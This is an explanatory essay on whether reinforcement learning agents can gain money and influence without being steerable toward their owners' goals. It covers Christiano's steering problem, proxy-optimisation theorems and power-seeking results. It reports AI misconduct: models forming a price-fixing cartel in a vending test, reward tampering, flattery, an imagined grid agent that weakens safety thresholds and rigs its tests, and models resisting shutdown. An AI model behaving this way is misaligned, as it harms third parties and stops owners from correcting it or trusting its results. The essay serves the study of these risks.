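# Whether powerful reinforcement learning agents can gain resources and influence without being steerable toward their owners' goals

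## What the question is and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. The method has produced agents that play games and control robots. Some researchers worry about what would happen if these agents became very good at making money, winning access and influencing people while nobody knew how to make them use those gains as their owners wished.

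In an undated note, *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a good reinforcement learning agent could probably acquire resources and expand its influence, but that nobody knew how to build a similarly effective agent that would eventually use them in a way "its owners would actually like". The question is about the gap between those two agents. An owner here is the person or body on whose behalf an agent runs and whose money, computers or authority it uses. Steering means getting the agent to use its abilities for what the owner wants, including wants the owner cannot state exactly. An endorsed use of resources is one the owner would approve of if they fully understood it. Christiano thought people would probably learn to build useful AI before, or alongside, dangerously powerful reinforcement learners, but he wanted a better answer than hoping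 for this.

### An agent that runs a shop

Suppose the owner of a small shop has an agent run it. Each morning the agent observes the stock, yesterday's sales and the emails from suppliers. It then takes actions, such as ordering crisps, changing a price or answering a complaint. The next morning it observes the new state of the shop and receives a reward, a number that here is the change in the shop's bank balance. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the same cycle for robots. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

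In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's task is to choose the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here s₀ is the shop's starting state, R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the expectation averages over everything the agent cannot predict, such as the weather and the customers. If each day's reward is that day's change in the balance, the rewards over a year add up to the closing balance minus the opening balance. Training therefore pushes the agent only to raise the closing balance, and the formula has no term for how the money came in. The balance is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner cares about, which may include a good reputation in the neighbourhood and avoiding legal trouble.

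An agent also trains in a limited range of situations, called its training distribution. It may have practised in one town, for example, with a dozen suppliers and ordinary customers. High reward within that range shows that the policy works there. It is weaker evidence about how the policy would do in a different town, and it gives little evidence about what goes on inside the agent. Training only finds a policy that collects a lot of reward in familiar situations, although people often say that a reinforcement learner "wants" reward.

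Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test similar to the imagined shop. In this test, by the AI security company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with refund demands. The score is the final money balance, averaged over five runs. That balance is used to evaluate a model that its developer has already trained, whereas the balance in the imagined shop is used to train the agent. The essay *The Era of Experience* proposes using such quantities for training, and lists profit, sales, likes and income among the signals that could supply rewards to agents connected to the world. A critic's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes this list to dispute the plan.

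### The steering problem

Christiano's first full treatment, *The steering problem* (2014), begins by supposing that AI research has succeeded. Someone has human-level cognitive abilities available as a black box, which takes in tasks and returns results without showing how it works. Christiano asks whether that person can write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. Research mostly aims to reproduce abilities such as prediction and planning, while Christiano asks how people would use those abilities once they had them.

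To make the question precise, he picked a particular human, called Hugh. A black box is "Hugh-level" at a task if it performs it as well as Hugh would. For example, a Hugh-level question-answerer gives probabilities that are never predictably worse than Hugh's. After any series of observations, a Hugh-level reinforcement learner's expected performance from then on is as good as Hugh's would be.

Usefulness is not a task with a score, so Christiano defined it by comparing projects. Let H be a box that consults Hugh, as if he were working remotely. A program P is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if anyone can take any project that relies on H for that purpose and efficiently convert it into one that relies on P. The new project must not need much more time, computing power or human labour, or have serious new side effects. For example, if a shop owner could leave Hugh in charge and go on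 holiday, she must be able to do the same with P. "Well-motivated" means, roughly, motivated to help the user's project succeed. Christiano later republished the opening parts in an abridged version, *The Steering Problem*, noting that his later writing had superseded most of the rest.

A Hugh-level reinforcement learner matches Hugh's ability to earn reward, but Christiano's discussion of delegation explains why its owner can't rely on it to act as Hugh would. An agent that works for reward does good work only where the owner can check the quality, and checking costs money. Unless the checks are extremely thorough or the problem is very simple, what the owner evaluates will differ from what she wants, and the agent will maximise what she evaluates. An agent with enough freedom may also find another route to the reward, such as altering the accounts from which the reward comes. The real Hugh,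 being well-motivated, would report a hole in the accounting system, whereas the learner might exploit it. Employers have all these problems with human staff too, and Christiano expected them to get considerably worse as machines became more powerful and more numerous.

More intelligence does not obviously make the steering problem easier. Christiano considered a box that could run any algorithm in a single step. The box would match Hugh at every precisely stated task, but Christiano found that it was still not immediately clear how to use it to solve the steering problem.

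Christiano singled out reinforcement learning because he thought it was almost impossible to avoid. His note concerns episodic reinforcement learning, in which the learner goes through a series of separate runs and receives a reward in each. One episode might be a year of running a shop. A learning algorithm is "competitive" with a given policy if its total reward over any series of episodes is almost as large as that policy would have earned, and the shortfall is its "regret". Christiano argued that an algorithm that performs well in the real world across many environments could also perform well on problems of this form. So anyone who can build powerful AI of any kind can probably build an effective reinforcement learner. The argument does not show that an effective reinforcement learner would be useful.

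After more work on the problem, he judged it "much easier than I anticipated" in a follow-up, *The state of the steering problem*, but called his own solution for reinforcement learners "definitely dubious".

### The company that maximises profit

The 2014 document sketched what might go wrong. If machines had human abilities, people could probably design autonomous corporations that were very good at growing, and if the machines cost less than human labour, these corporations could displace ordinary firms. Such a corporation might spread across the world, pay people to protect it, make well-crafted moral appeals for equal treatment and campaign to change policy. It might bring large benefits at first but still be hard to remove once it no longer served anyone's interests.

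In November 2016 Christiano developed the sketch into the thought experiment that later writers discuss. He assumed that highly capable AI would come from scaling up known methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works, and that it would probably be trained with reinforcement learning. In the thought experiment, people train this AI to maximise profit and use it to run a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a company that has shareholders but uses software in place of human managers.

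The DAO makes widgets more cheaply than human firms and takes their customers. But because it is rewarded for profit, a powerful agent will also get good at influencing government policy, or at extorting or manipulating other actors, if doing so is profitable. This may suit the shareholders for a while, provided they control the hardware or the reward signal and the law can still restrain the company. As AI improves, however, such organisations grow much more powerful than their owners or the police. Christiano saw no ready way to make a DAO this powerful represent its shareholders' interests, or to govern a world that DAOs dominated. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in his *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*, including Christiano's remark that he felt "pessimistic about human prospects in such a world".

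In this story, the DAO keeps getting better at what its owners trained it to do, and nothing malfunctions. The problem is how it uses what it gains.

By "ready", Christiano meant that people already knew how to build it. He knew of many approaches to steering such a system and did not claim that steering was impossible, but he considered these approaches research projects. In 2016, a programmer could write down a reinforcement learning algorithm and say that it might reach superhuman performance with enough computing power and adjustment, but nobody could write down code and say the same about representing a shareholder. Because the claim is about what people knew how to build at the time, later work could overturn it.

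Christiano also considered the obvious precaution of tightly restricting such agents or deliberately weakening them. Each firm would then gain by quietly loosening its own restrictions, and a few firms that did so might overtake a cautious majority. He thought the world could probably cope with this, but he was unhappy with that level of confidence.

### Two sources of the gap

An agent can part ways with its owner for two quite different reasons, and the DAO illustrates only one of them.

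The owner may be unable to write a reward that captures what they want. Researchers call this goal misspecification, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the result of a flawed specification "specification gaming". The shopkeeping agent that refuses every refund because refunds lower the balance is an example of goal misspecification, and so is the DAO. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. Reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, also falls into this category.

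Alternatively, the reward may be fine but the trained agent may pursue something else. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to a goal other than the intended one. The same safety report gives the standard example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The same could happen with the shop. If every crowded shop in training was also profitable, "fill the shop" and "raise the balance" earned equal reward, so training did not favour the intended goal. On a street where people come indoors to shelter from the rain, the agent might skilfully fill the shop and lose money. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) stresses that this can happen even with a perfectly specified goal.

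With a misspecified goal, the balance is high but the owner is unhappy with the result, while a misgeneralised goal can reduce the balance itself once conditions change. A better measure of what the owner wants can help with the first problem but not the second, because an agent with a misgeneralised goal never learned to pursue the measure.

Christiano's steering problem mainly covers misspecification, since it assumes a black box that provides abilities without goals of their own. He acknowledged this limit in a forum note introducing the problem, where he said developers might introduce undesired goal-directed behaviour while building the abilities, by accident or because it was the easiest way to get them. Elsewhere he imagined a reinforcement learner deciding at a key moment that it cared more about self-actualisation than about reward. Humans are a precedent, since evolution selected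 them for reproduction but they often decide that other things matter more.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found many cases of misspecification in both narrow and general-purpose systems, but little evidence that misgeneralisation was then a major cause of problems in general-purpose ones. The two can also combine. The Google DeepMind paper describes an experiment in which systems could earn reward during training for small faults such as flattering the user, and occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their reward.

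A learned goal that nobody intended need not be dangerous, either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical review, describes an agent trained to open chests with keys that came to collect keys as well as open chests. The review argues that definitions of misalignment broad enough to include such cases cannot support a conclusion about AI disempowering humanity. That seems right, so an example of either source shows that the gap exists but not how large it is.

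### Three standards for one act

People who say that an agent "behaved well" may mean that it obeyed its instruction, that it did what its owner would endorse, or that it avoided harming third parties, such as customers and rivals. Price-fixing shows that an agent can do one of these without doing all three.

Andon Labs told the agents in its vending test to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance. Futurism reported in February 2026 that, in a version with several competing machines at one location, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. A later model, Claude Opus 5, noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it later moved towards similar coordination anyway, proposing to split up products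 or set price floors.

By the standard of obedience there is little to object to, because a cartel raises the balance and the instruction excluded nothing. Most real owners would take another view once they understood what the agent had done. The law firm DLA Piper reports that in July 2026 a federal court in Illinois gave preliminary approval to settlements of over $37 million between one maker of plastic pipe and buyers who accused it of fixing prices. And the customers of a real cartel pay more whatever its owner thinks. (No customer paid anything in the simulation, and a model may act differently in what it takes to be a game.)

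An unscrupulous owner might endorse a cartel that nobody was likely to discover. An agent that formed one would then be following its instructions and doing what its owner endorsed, and would fail only by harming others. That would be a serious problem, but it would come from a bad owner with a well-steered agent, and better steering would make it worse. Conversely, an agent that turns down the cartel and earns less as a result arguably disobeys an instruction to do "whatever it takes", but does what a sensible owner would have wanted. The gap concerns whether the owner would endorse what the agent does, so evidence that an agent broke an instruction or hurt a stranger is relevant only if there is also some reason to think the owner would have objected.

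### Four positions

One position holds that agents able to gain resources and influence will come long before agents that act as their owners would endorse, because a bank balance can serve directly as a reward, whereas an owner's wishes cannot. Another holds that capable agents will seek resources whatever their goals, because money and computing power help with almost any task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued this in a passage that Taylor and colleagues (2016) quote. A more hopeful view is that any agent good enough to be worth having is already steerable. Christiano came close to this view in *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, where he suggested that an AI could acquire resources, avoid anything really objectionable and consult its owner later, all with very little loss. Hanson holds that owners can live with imperfect steering, because if one company has advanced abilities,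 governments, courts and most other organisations will have similar ones.

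## The argument that profit can be scored and wishes cannot

A shop owner can read her bank balance every evening, but she may need years to find out whether the shop did its neighbourhood any good. The most direct argument for expecting a gap starts from this difference:

1. Reinforcement learning finds policies that score well on whatever people can measure cheaply and soon.
2. People can measure money, users and market share cheaply and soon.
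3. Often, people cannot measure cheaply or soon whether an agent used its resources well.
4. So training improves an agent's skill at gaining resources faster than it improves the agent's use of them.

Trial and error takes many trials, and each one needs a score. If an expert needs a week to produce a score, the designers can run very few trials, and a score that arrives after ten years is too late to use in training. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contrasts persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he should. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and keep the ones that work. Someone trying to help him decide has no such signal, because the answer depends on what sort of society Bob wants and whether Alice would help to create it.

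Christiano lists several pairs of this kind, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime. One pair complicates the argument because it contrasts increasing one's wealth on paper, which is easy to measure, with increasing one's effective control over resources, which is not. Similarly, a company's market share next quarter is easier to measure than its standing with regulators in fifteen years. The premises therefore support the prediction that agents will become good at raising near-term numbers. Predicting that they will also build up lasting power requires a further argument.

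Economists described a similar pattern in human workers long ago. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI. Their agent divides a limited effort among many qualities, of which the evaluation covers only some. If the owner gives quality i the weight wᵢ and the evaluation gives it rᵢ, the agent acts as if its weight were

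$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if the evaluation covers } i, \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not.}$$

λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score drives the agent's behaviour, rather than the owner's goals. If all the w's and r's are 1 and λ is one half, an uncovered quality gets half the weight of a covered one. If each quality also grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the uncovered one gets only a quarter of the effort.

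Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools. Each tool adds something to check, and each pair of tools may too. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. But this share counts every quality equally, and an owner may not care much about most of the pairs. They also take λ as given, when much of the dispute is about whether better training could bring it close to zero.

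*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the same worry in terms of cost. It defines a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cost-effectively minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap is negative when people can afford to verify more tasks than agents can do cost-effectively. But as computing power grows, agents become able to do nearly all tasks, while people's capacity to verify them stays limited. On this account, the conclusion depends on whether the cost of verifying tasks falls as fast as the cost of doing them.

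### An AI that runs a conference

Christiano's example of a job that resists scoring, in *The steering problem*, is running an academic conference. He considered three approaches.

The owner wants many things from a conference, perhaps including good talks, useful chance meetings and a fair choice of speakers. Specifying the goal by writing down exactly what makes a conference good or bad would therefore take a very long time or be impossible.

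She could have the AI imitate successful organisers. An imitator can't do better than the people it copies, so she would give up the extra ability that made a powerful AI attractive. Christiano expected it to do worse than them in practice, unless somebody told it which features of their conferences mattered and why. For example, it might copy their long coffee breaks but hold them somewhere people can't talk.

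Or she could have the agent maximise her satisfaction with the conference, but its work would again be hard to check. A thorough evaluation would take a lot of time and effort, and a superficial one would lead the agent to design a conference that does well on superficial measures.

An owner who only wanted to make money from the conference would have none of these problems, because she could score the AI on ticket sales minus costs. The example does not rule out combining methods, though. An AI might begin by imitating good organisers and then use feedback to improve on them a little. Christiano said solutions existed for limited domains and weak agents, so his claim is that these solutions would not keep up as agents became more capable.

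### When a whole society runs on proxies

Part I of *What failure looks like* extends the problem from one conference to a society in which AI does much of the work. Companies use profit as a proxy for value to consumers, police forces use complaints and people's reported sense of security, and legislators use the appearance of solving problems. At first these measures roughly track what people want. As the AI gets better at improving the measures, it finds ways to do so without giving people what they want. Profit comes to depend on manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and complaints fall because the police suppress them.

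Christiano's example of the investors bears most directly on the gap. They hold shares in increasingly profitable companies, like the shareholders of the autonomous company in his earlier thought experiment, and some try to spend their profits on changing the world. Eventually, advisers surround them and manipulate them into believing that they have had an impact. The investors still legally own the money, but they can no longer tell whether anyone is using it as they wished.

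People can correct such failures for a while by improving the proxies and banning particular abuses. In Christiano's story, this stops working when the system becomes too complex for people to understand. They then need AI to make the corrections, and they train that AI by trial and error on another measurable goal. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because many of them really are getting richer.

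Critics asked why people would not simply stop in time. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, offered five reasons:

- A company or police department that refuses to use such systems falls behind those that use them, so each has an incentive to carry on even if all would gain by stopping.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. Clarke's example is the $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the American government in 2019.
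- It may be unclear whether anything is wrong. Every number that people use as a target will be improving, while critics can point only to a vague sense that life is not as good as it could be.
- Society may come to depend on the systems as it depends on electricity. If AI does the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools close, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again.
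- The systems may work against correction. Those trained to improve statistics make problems harder to see, and more general ones may resist changes that would lower their scores.

How strongly an AI would resist depends on how far ahead it plans. Clarke imagines a police AI that minimises complaints by the end of each day. It would not spend years persuading the public that complaining is useless, but it might give better protection to people who don't complain.

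Clarke called his historical evidence "far from decisive", and his examples support the argument unevenly. In New Zealand, individual Māori tribes gained from trading land for British guns and tools, but Māori as a group lost heavily. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. This shows how early gains can hide a loss of control, but the British had their own plans and weren't maximising a badly chosen number. CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, fits the argument better. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Yet academics also work under pressure to publish, and Clarke thinks that system may still do more good than harm.

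Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, replied that dependence and active opposition were his main reasons for expecting people to get stuck. He also doubted that AI would make failures harder to detect, because while correction is still possible, AI would mostly replace individual humans, whose brains are even harder to inspect. Clarke largely accepted this, but worried that institutions built out of AI systems might be organised in ways people could not follow. He left open how bad the result would be, with possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people kept correcting the proxies until the proxies captured most of what mattered.

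### A model of the neglected attribute

The story depends on proxies that help at first and later do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this must happen. In their model, L numbers called attributes describe the state of the world. The owner's true utility U rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent her from having unlimited amounts of all of them at once. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, called its floor. The agent's proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

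Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the agent could lower it a little further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be bad for the owner, since an omitted attribute may matter little. The main theorem adds two conditions. The first, called compactness, means roughly that for any level of utility the owner names, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. Under these conditions, the agent eventually pushes true utility below the level she named, however low it is. This holds for every increasing proxy that omits an attribute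 and for any search method the agent uses.

One example of the model is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but score the system only on revenue and engagement quality. True utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes the score includes.

The imagined shop gives a smaller case, simple enough to solve by hand. The agent has ten units of effort and puts x into profit and y into fair dealing. The owner's true value is √x + √y, so she cares equally about both, and each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The proxy includes only the profit term, √x.

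| Profit, x | Fair dealing, y | Proxy, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At (2, 8) the shop puts too little effort into profit, so the agent helps the owner by moving effort there. True value peaks at (5, 5). By (8, 2) the proxy has doubled, but true value has fallen back to its level at (2, 8). Moving the last unit of effort to profit does the most damage, raising the proxy by 0.16 and lowering true value by 0.84.

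### Are the conditions right?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that optimising a proxy tends to go wrong but disputes that compactness explains why. He thinks the condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak an assumption because the theorem guarantees harm only if a floor is low enough, and real floors may not be. In one example, the attributes are happiness and beauty, and the proxy measures only happiness. Compactness holds, but the agent raises total value from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty reaches its floor before trading it for happiness does much damage.

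The condition is too strong because it excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get. The shop is such a case, since its true value can't fall below zero, yet the agent still turns a good shop into a bad one.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every achievable state that is best for the owner, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. An agent that fully maximises the proxy then never reaches a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Full maximisation then leaves the owner worse off than if she had done nothing. Neth's conditions also require less precision about value than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only that states can be ranked as better or worse.

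The shop meets both conditions if it starts at (2, 8). But if it starts out badly run, with one unit of effort on profit, four on fair dealing and five wasted, its true value is only √1 + √4 = 3. Even an agent that puts all ten units into profit would raise this to 3.16, so the owner gains and Actual Balance fails. Minimal Balance still holds, because (5, 5) would be better. The risk from a proxy therefore depends partly on how well things are already going, and a society with working courts and honest shops has more to lose than the owner of one failing business.

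These results concern the long run and do not predict how quickly the harm occurs. The basic model also leaves out uncertainty and other agents. Neth notes that an agent without full control of its surroundings may never reduce the omitted attributes to their minimum values, but he thinks it unwise to rely on that.

### When a proxy is good enough

Neth measures the loss from using a proxy in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable value minus the value the owner gets when the agent maximises the proxy. In the shop, this is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. If discovering and maximising her true values would lose the owner more than this, she should keep the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the value at her starting point minus the value she gets under the proxy. It is 1.08 for the shop that starts at (2, 8) and −0.16, a gain, for the badly run shop.

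Real profits also depend partly on fair dealing, because customers who feel cheated stop coming. Suppose their reactions change the proxy to √x + ½√y. The agent now stops at (8, 2) instead of continuing to (10, 0), and the owner is no worse off than at (2, 8). If customers' reactions make fair dealing count four-fifths as much as direct effort on profit, the agent stops near (6.1, 3.9), within one per cent of the best possible value. This is the strongest reason to doubt the argument in ordinary commerce, where the law and a firm's reputation already make many kinds of bad conduct unprofitable. The protection weakens if the agent learns to hide its conduct from customers, as Christiano's companies do.

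It also matters where a proxy's errors lie. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that essentially no pair of reward functions is "unhackable", which means that for almost any proxy, some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. But an agent may never find that change. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on selecting ever more strongly for a high proxy score. Selection stays useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measurement, because the top scorers are then mostly good. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common, the top scorers are mostly mistakes, and further selection becomes useless or harmful. For the shop, selecting for profit stays useful if the most profitable plans are mostly excellent products, but not if they are mostly frauds.

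Agents don't exploit every error, either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes between a proxy rating a bad output above the best one, which invites reward hacking, and a proxy giving a bad output only a middling score. If the agent already produces that output often, the middling score can keep the agent producing it for a while and slow its progress.

Profit brings a particular risk because most owners want money as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight confusion between means and ends can have very bad results. In its example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state that is worth nothing. At each step there, it has a small probability of moving to a means state, which has a value of −1 to the owner for every step the agent spends in it. From the means state, the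 agent can move to the end state, which is worth a large amount, and then it returns to the ordinary state.

Suppose the end is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves on earns the owner about 0.97 per step. If the proxy also pays 5 for each step at the means, then under the proxy, moving on scores about 1.03 per step and staying at the means forever scores 5. The agent therefore stays, and the owner loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

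The example works only if the agent can't reach the end often but can linger at the means. Marklund and his co-authors do not discuss money, but it seems to fit. An owner saving to open a clinic can open it only once, while her agent can keep saving indefinitely. They cite a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. Researchers had trained its reward on human feedback. The reward was higher in states that usually led to success, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

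The same three researchers later asked how much a proxy must convey about an owner's wishes before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a lower bound of the form

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\times D.$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r*. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the single most achievable outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If p is one in a million, the designers must in effect describe about a million acceptable outcomes, so that the agent has alternatives when most prove impossible. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suppose that describing one outcome might take terabytes,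 and that the designers might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This describes most people's wishes poorly, since an owner who objects to cheating one supplier will object to cheating the next. A second version of the theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can still be enormous. Because the theorem assumes that little carries over from one situation to another, experiments are needed to determine how far a trained system can generalise an owner's wishes.

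They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If designers hold an agent close enough to harmless default behaviour, then under a mild condition some proxy containing very little information does better than the default. Developers already do something like this when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, not how an owner can find them. A rival may also prefer an agent with fewer limits.

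### Stopping at the peak

The shop owner would do best to let her agent work until it reached (5, 5) and then switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this option. If the agent might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces an omitted attribute only as much as its gains in the proxy require.

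The owner can get steady improvement from such an agent by scoring it on whatever she currently values most at the margin. At (2, 8), extra effort on profit adds value at a rate of about 0.35 per unit, compared with 0.18 for fair dealing, so she should score profit. The two rates are equal at (5, 5), and beyond that point she should score fair dealing. The agent must change things slowly enough for her to react, and it must not interfere when she changes the score. Neth objects that she must also know these rates. She would hardly need a proxy if she could measure what fair dealing was worth to her at every point.

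He considers a less demanding method, which he calls "chill optimization". The owner only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse. When they get worse, she stops the agent, looks for a better proxy and tries again.

Even this is difficult near the peak, where true value barely changes. Moving from (5, 5) to (6, 4) lowers it by only about 0.02, so a small overshoot does the owner little harm. But if she notices nothing until value has fallen by five per cent, she stops at about (8, 2) and has lost everything she had gained. She also stops at (8, 2) if the agent shifts one unit of effort each month and complaints take three months to reach her. She must also work out whether the agent caused the decline, since a new competitor or a bad winter could have done so.

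Some harms do not lower the score until they happen. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that runs an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The outage record would keep improving until a major blackout.

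Switching an agent off also works only if the agent allows it. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still considers getting an agent to allow shutdown easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

The owner herself may not want to stop the agent at (5, 5), where the proxy is 2.24 and could still rise by 41 per cent. Her bank and investors see the proxy, and a competitor who lets an agent keep running will soon report a higher one.

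## The argument that agents seek resources whatever their goals

An agent that has become good at raising this quarter's profit has no obvious reason to build up lasting power. Steve Omohundro published the best-known argument that it would do so anyway in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book. They argued that more money, computing power or information helps an agent with almost any goal, and that an agent can't pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. This is called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and turns the whole planet into computers to help it.

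An agent can therefore be good at gaining resources even if it has the wrong goal. Suppose a shop owner tries to train an agent to serve the neighbourhood, but it learns to pursue a crowded shop, a wide range of stock or a large number of online reviews. Money helps with all of these, so the mistake changes what the agent will eventually do with money but not how good it is at making it. Training may also fail to correct the mistake. It changes an agent that is bad at making money, because that agent scores badly, but one that makes money for the wrong purpose may score as well as one with the right purpose, at least until it starts spending.

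In Bostrom's version of the argument, power would help most agents, so many of them will pursue it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this does not follow, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that pursuing some power is different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. However, an agent that never seeks that much power is still a problem for its owner if it pursues resources in ways she would not endorse.

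### What "most reward functions" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the informal argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an optimal policy, which collects as much reward as possible. They ask what such policies do when the rewards could be almost anything.

Suppose an agent has some savings. It can spend them all today on an aquarium, which is for sale only today, or keep the money and buy a bakery, a clinic or a delivery van next year. Every purchase is final, and the agent collects the reward for what it owns forever. Each of the four purchases has a random reward between 0 and 1, independent of the others, and the agent is patient enough that a year's delay hardly matters. The aquarium has a one in four chance of being the best of the four, so keeping the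 money is better three times in four. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the aquarium with a year of holding cash, and would choose each half the time.

Turner and his co-authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

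Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience, since a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. V*ᴿ(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards if its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the state it is already in, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. After buying the aquarium, the agent's power is the average of one random draw, which is 1/2. If it keeps the money, its power is the average of the highest of three draws, which is 3/4. (This equals the earlier probability only because the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.)

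The theorem does not depend on random rewards. Suppose any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, are assigned to the four outcomes in every possible order. The aquarium gets the highest number in six of the 24 arrangements, and waiting is better in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that it holds at least as often as its opposite among the rearrangements of any reward function.

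Their general result compares the futures open to an agent after each of two moves. Roughly, if the futures after one move include a relabelled copy of those after the other, at least as many reward functions favour the move with more options as favour the other. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time, they also prove that optimal policies tend not to end up in any given state if there are others where the agent could stay. Being switched off is usually such a state, and an agent that enters it can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the nearest ghost is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

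The vote gives every arrangement the same weight, but designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find an arrangement that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The result also depends on how one lists the outcomes. If the buyer of the aquarium could choose among ten kinds of fish, each with its own reward, spending the money at once would be best in ten out of every thirteen arrangements.

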